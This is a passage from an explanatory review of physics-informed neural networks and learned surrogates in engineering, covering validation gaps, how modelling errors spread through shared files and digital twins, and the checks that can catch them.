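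The 212 studies almost never measured the drawbacks of adding physics. Only one reported the amount of computation for every model it compared. None linked a gain in accuracy to better maintenance decisions or lower costs, and the vast majority gave predictions without error bars.

Research on buildings has similar gaps. *Physics-informed machine learning for building performance simulation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 50 most relevant of 219 shortlisted papers. Most of the studies measured average errors and tested their models offline on historical data. Validation with live measurements is "seldom achieved", partly because building operators keep temperatures within a narrow, comfortable range. The records therefore contain little about heat waves, cold snaps or unusual heating settings.

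Jiang and colleagues describe an ordinary recurrent network, without built-in physics, that predicted recorded room temperatures reasonably well. However, its predictions did not respond correctly when researchers changed the heating and cooling power. A controller that used the network to choose the power could therefore fail, even though the network had passed the usual accuracy test.

Neither review estimates how many of the models were wrong. A model without an ablation or a field test may still be accurate, but readers have less reason to trust it.

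### How one error can reach many models

Shared software can spread such errors. If a team's shared configuration file contains the wrong diffusivity for the rod, a PINN and a conventional solver that both read the file will predict the same wrong temperature, and comparing them will show almost perfect agreement. Every other network trained from the file will have the same error.

That example is hypothetical, but Xu and colleagues attribute the single-precision failures described earlier partly to a shared default, the stopping rule of a popular software library.

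Errors also get through when a team accepts a network because its training loss is low. In the wrong-coefficient experiments described earlier, badly wrong networks would have passed a loss limit of 0.01. If a team then uses an accepted network to generate training data for other models, those models can learn its errors too, and their test results will look good if the test data come from the same network.

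Errors in conventional simulations can spread in the same way. *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems* (Roohi, 2026) discusses networks that imitate simulations of very thin gases, which must assume how gas molecules exchange energy and momentum with the walls. Real walls vary in material, roughness and contamination, but a network trained on one assumption inherits that assumption, and its output doesn't show it. Roohi distinguishes three levels of evidence: the network matches the simulation, the simulation matches experiments, and the network itself matches experiments. Most studies reach the first level, and far fewer address the third.

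A model can also do well on its makers' tests but give wrong predictions under the conditions in which other people use it. Roohi notes that researchers often run many closely spaced simulations and hold out a random selection for testing, so each test case has near-duplicates in the training data. When his group held out the extreme conditions instead, the error was routinely several times larger.

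In *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, Zhang (2026) measured this effect with laboratory data on droplets in tiny channels. The model was a set of decision trees, not a PINN.

| Test data | Average error in droplet diameter | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Held out at random from the main data set | 5.3% | 91% |
| 64 results from other publications | 11.0% | 55% |

A separate physics-guided model did not beat the published baseline on new chemical conditions, so adding physics was no guarantee of better transfer.

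Building these models takes so much computation that a team has good reason to reuse them widely. For a standard problem of flow through porous material, Huang and colleagues calculated that a neural operator with an error below 1% would have to answer more than 30,000 queries before it saved any computation. Any systematic error in a model used that often affects thousands of results.

The word "physics" may also make people less careful. Roohi argues that "physics-informed" has become a quality signal, although people apply it to soft and hard constraints alike. Braun and colleagues found several studies that called a model interpretable solely because it included physical knowledge. They also warn that a model that enforces only part of the physics can look misleadingly consistent when the omitted part becomes dominant. These are expert judgements, and neither Roohi nor Braun and colleagues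 measured whether the label changes how carefully people check a model. Researchers could test this by giving engineers the same faulty model with and without the label.

### Uses on real equipment and the record of harm

Many proposed uses involve digital twins, which are models of a particular machine or building that engineers update with measurements. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes testing a heating and cooling controller on a twin before letting it operate the building. This is safer than experimenting on the building, but the test depends on the twin's accuracy. If the twin omits a heat loss, engineers could tune a controller on the flawed twin and then use the same twin to approve it.

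Some digital twins can act without human intervention. According to *Engineering Hybrid Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Next-Generation Electricity Systems* (2026), twins connected to a factory's production software trigger automated actions on equipment. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (2026) proposes a PINN for controlling columns that separate liquids and detecting faults in them. The PINN combines physical laws with results from Aspen, a commercial process simulator, so both could leave out the same effect.

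Braun and colleagues describe several studies of turbines. Badora and colleagues (2023) used a network containing a standard law of crack growth to predict how cracks grow in a gas turbine nozzle. Jin and colleagues (2024) reported fewer false alarms from a fault detector, but they tested it on one turbine with a single documented fault. These studies used data from real machines, but that does not mean operators relied on the models. None of the 212 studies showed a model deployed in operation, and Braun and colleagues judged most of the methods to be at the laboratory stage. Raissi and colleagues (2024) report industrial uptake, so companies may be using PINNs without publishing the details.

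None of the studies discussed here documents an accident, injury or equipment failure that investigators traced to wrong or missing physics in a PINN. The evidence of danger is failed test problems and gaps in validation. But the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no harm has occurred, because research papers on new methods are a poor place to look for accidents. Finding out would require searching incident databases and reports by regulators and manufacturers. Even then, investigators might have blamed a sensor or a worn part for a failure that began with a wrong prediction.

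### Where other checks would catch the error

For many forward problems, comparison with a conventional solver would quickly expose a badly trained PINN. *Beyond Data-Driven* (2026) reports that conventional solvers routinely reach relative errors of 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹² on simple test problems, while standard PINNs often stall between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. Huang and colleagues keep conventional solvers as the default wherever a result needs certification. In fields that follow this advice, a PINN would not be the only basis for a safety decision. Using a conventional solver protects against poor training, but not against errors caused by something left out of both the PINN and the solver.

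Measurements can catch both kinds of error. Ramirez and colleagues (2024), whose work Braun and colleagues describe, used a PINN to estimate temperatures inside an electrical transformer at a floating solar plant. Their simplified equation assumed that heat spread in one dimension from a uniform source. They compared the estimates with readings from fibre-optic sensors and with a conventional solution. If the simplification had left out an important path for heat, the sensor readings could have revealed the omission under the conditions tested.

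How soon people notice an error also depends on the application. People in an office will notice within hours if a controller lets the room get too cold, whereas a wrong forecast of slow crack growth may look fine for years. Regular inspections shorten that delay. Ellis and colleagues (2022) used crack measurements from routine maintenance to correct a physical model of rotor blades. The combined model was more accurate than either the physical model alone or several purely data-driven models.

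Adding physics has also improved predictions in convincing comparisons. K. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that their model of wear on high-speed cutting tools was clearly more accurate than an otherwise identical model without the physics. Jiang and colleagues list similar gains for buildings. Di Natale and colleagues' physics-based network predicted temperatures in homes with several rooms with an average error of 1.17 °C, compared with 1.27 °C for an ordinary recurrent network and 1.79 °C for a simplified thermal model. Lee and colleagues cut the typical error in an office from 1.51 °C to 0.78 °C. However, Xiao and You's constrained model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network.

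Some of these building models have controlled real rooms. In a three-month experiment, a model from Jiang and colleagues showed a potential energy saving of 34%. In a longer experiment, Wang and Dong reported savings of 57% and 48% with two types of controller. These figures compare a complete new control system with the old one, so they don't measure how much the physics contributed. But the experiments do show that the models were good enough to run a building under ordinary conditions. Jiang and Dong also tested a model on data from a power outage, when conditions were far from normal, and it still predicted the right temperature trend.

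Physics can help even when researchers know that their equation is incomplete. A. Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated vibrations in an aircraft engine coupling but could not measure the force driving them. They trained a second network to infer that force, an approach similar to the discrepancy terms described earlier. On a test rig, their method had substantially lower errors than standard PINNs.
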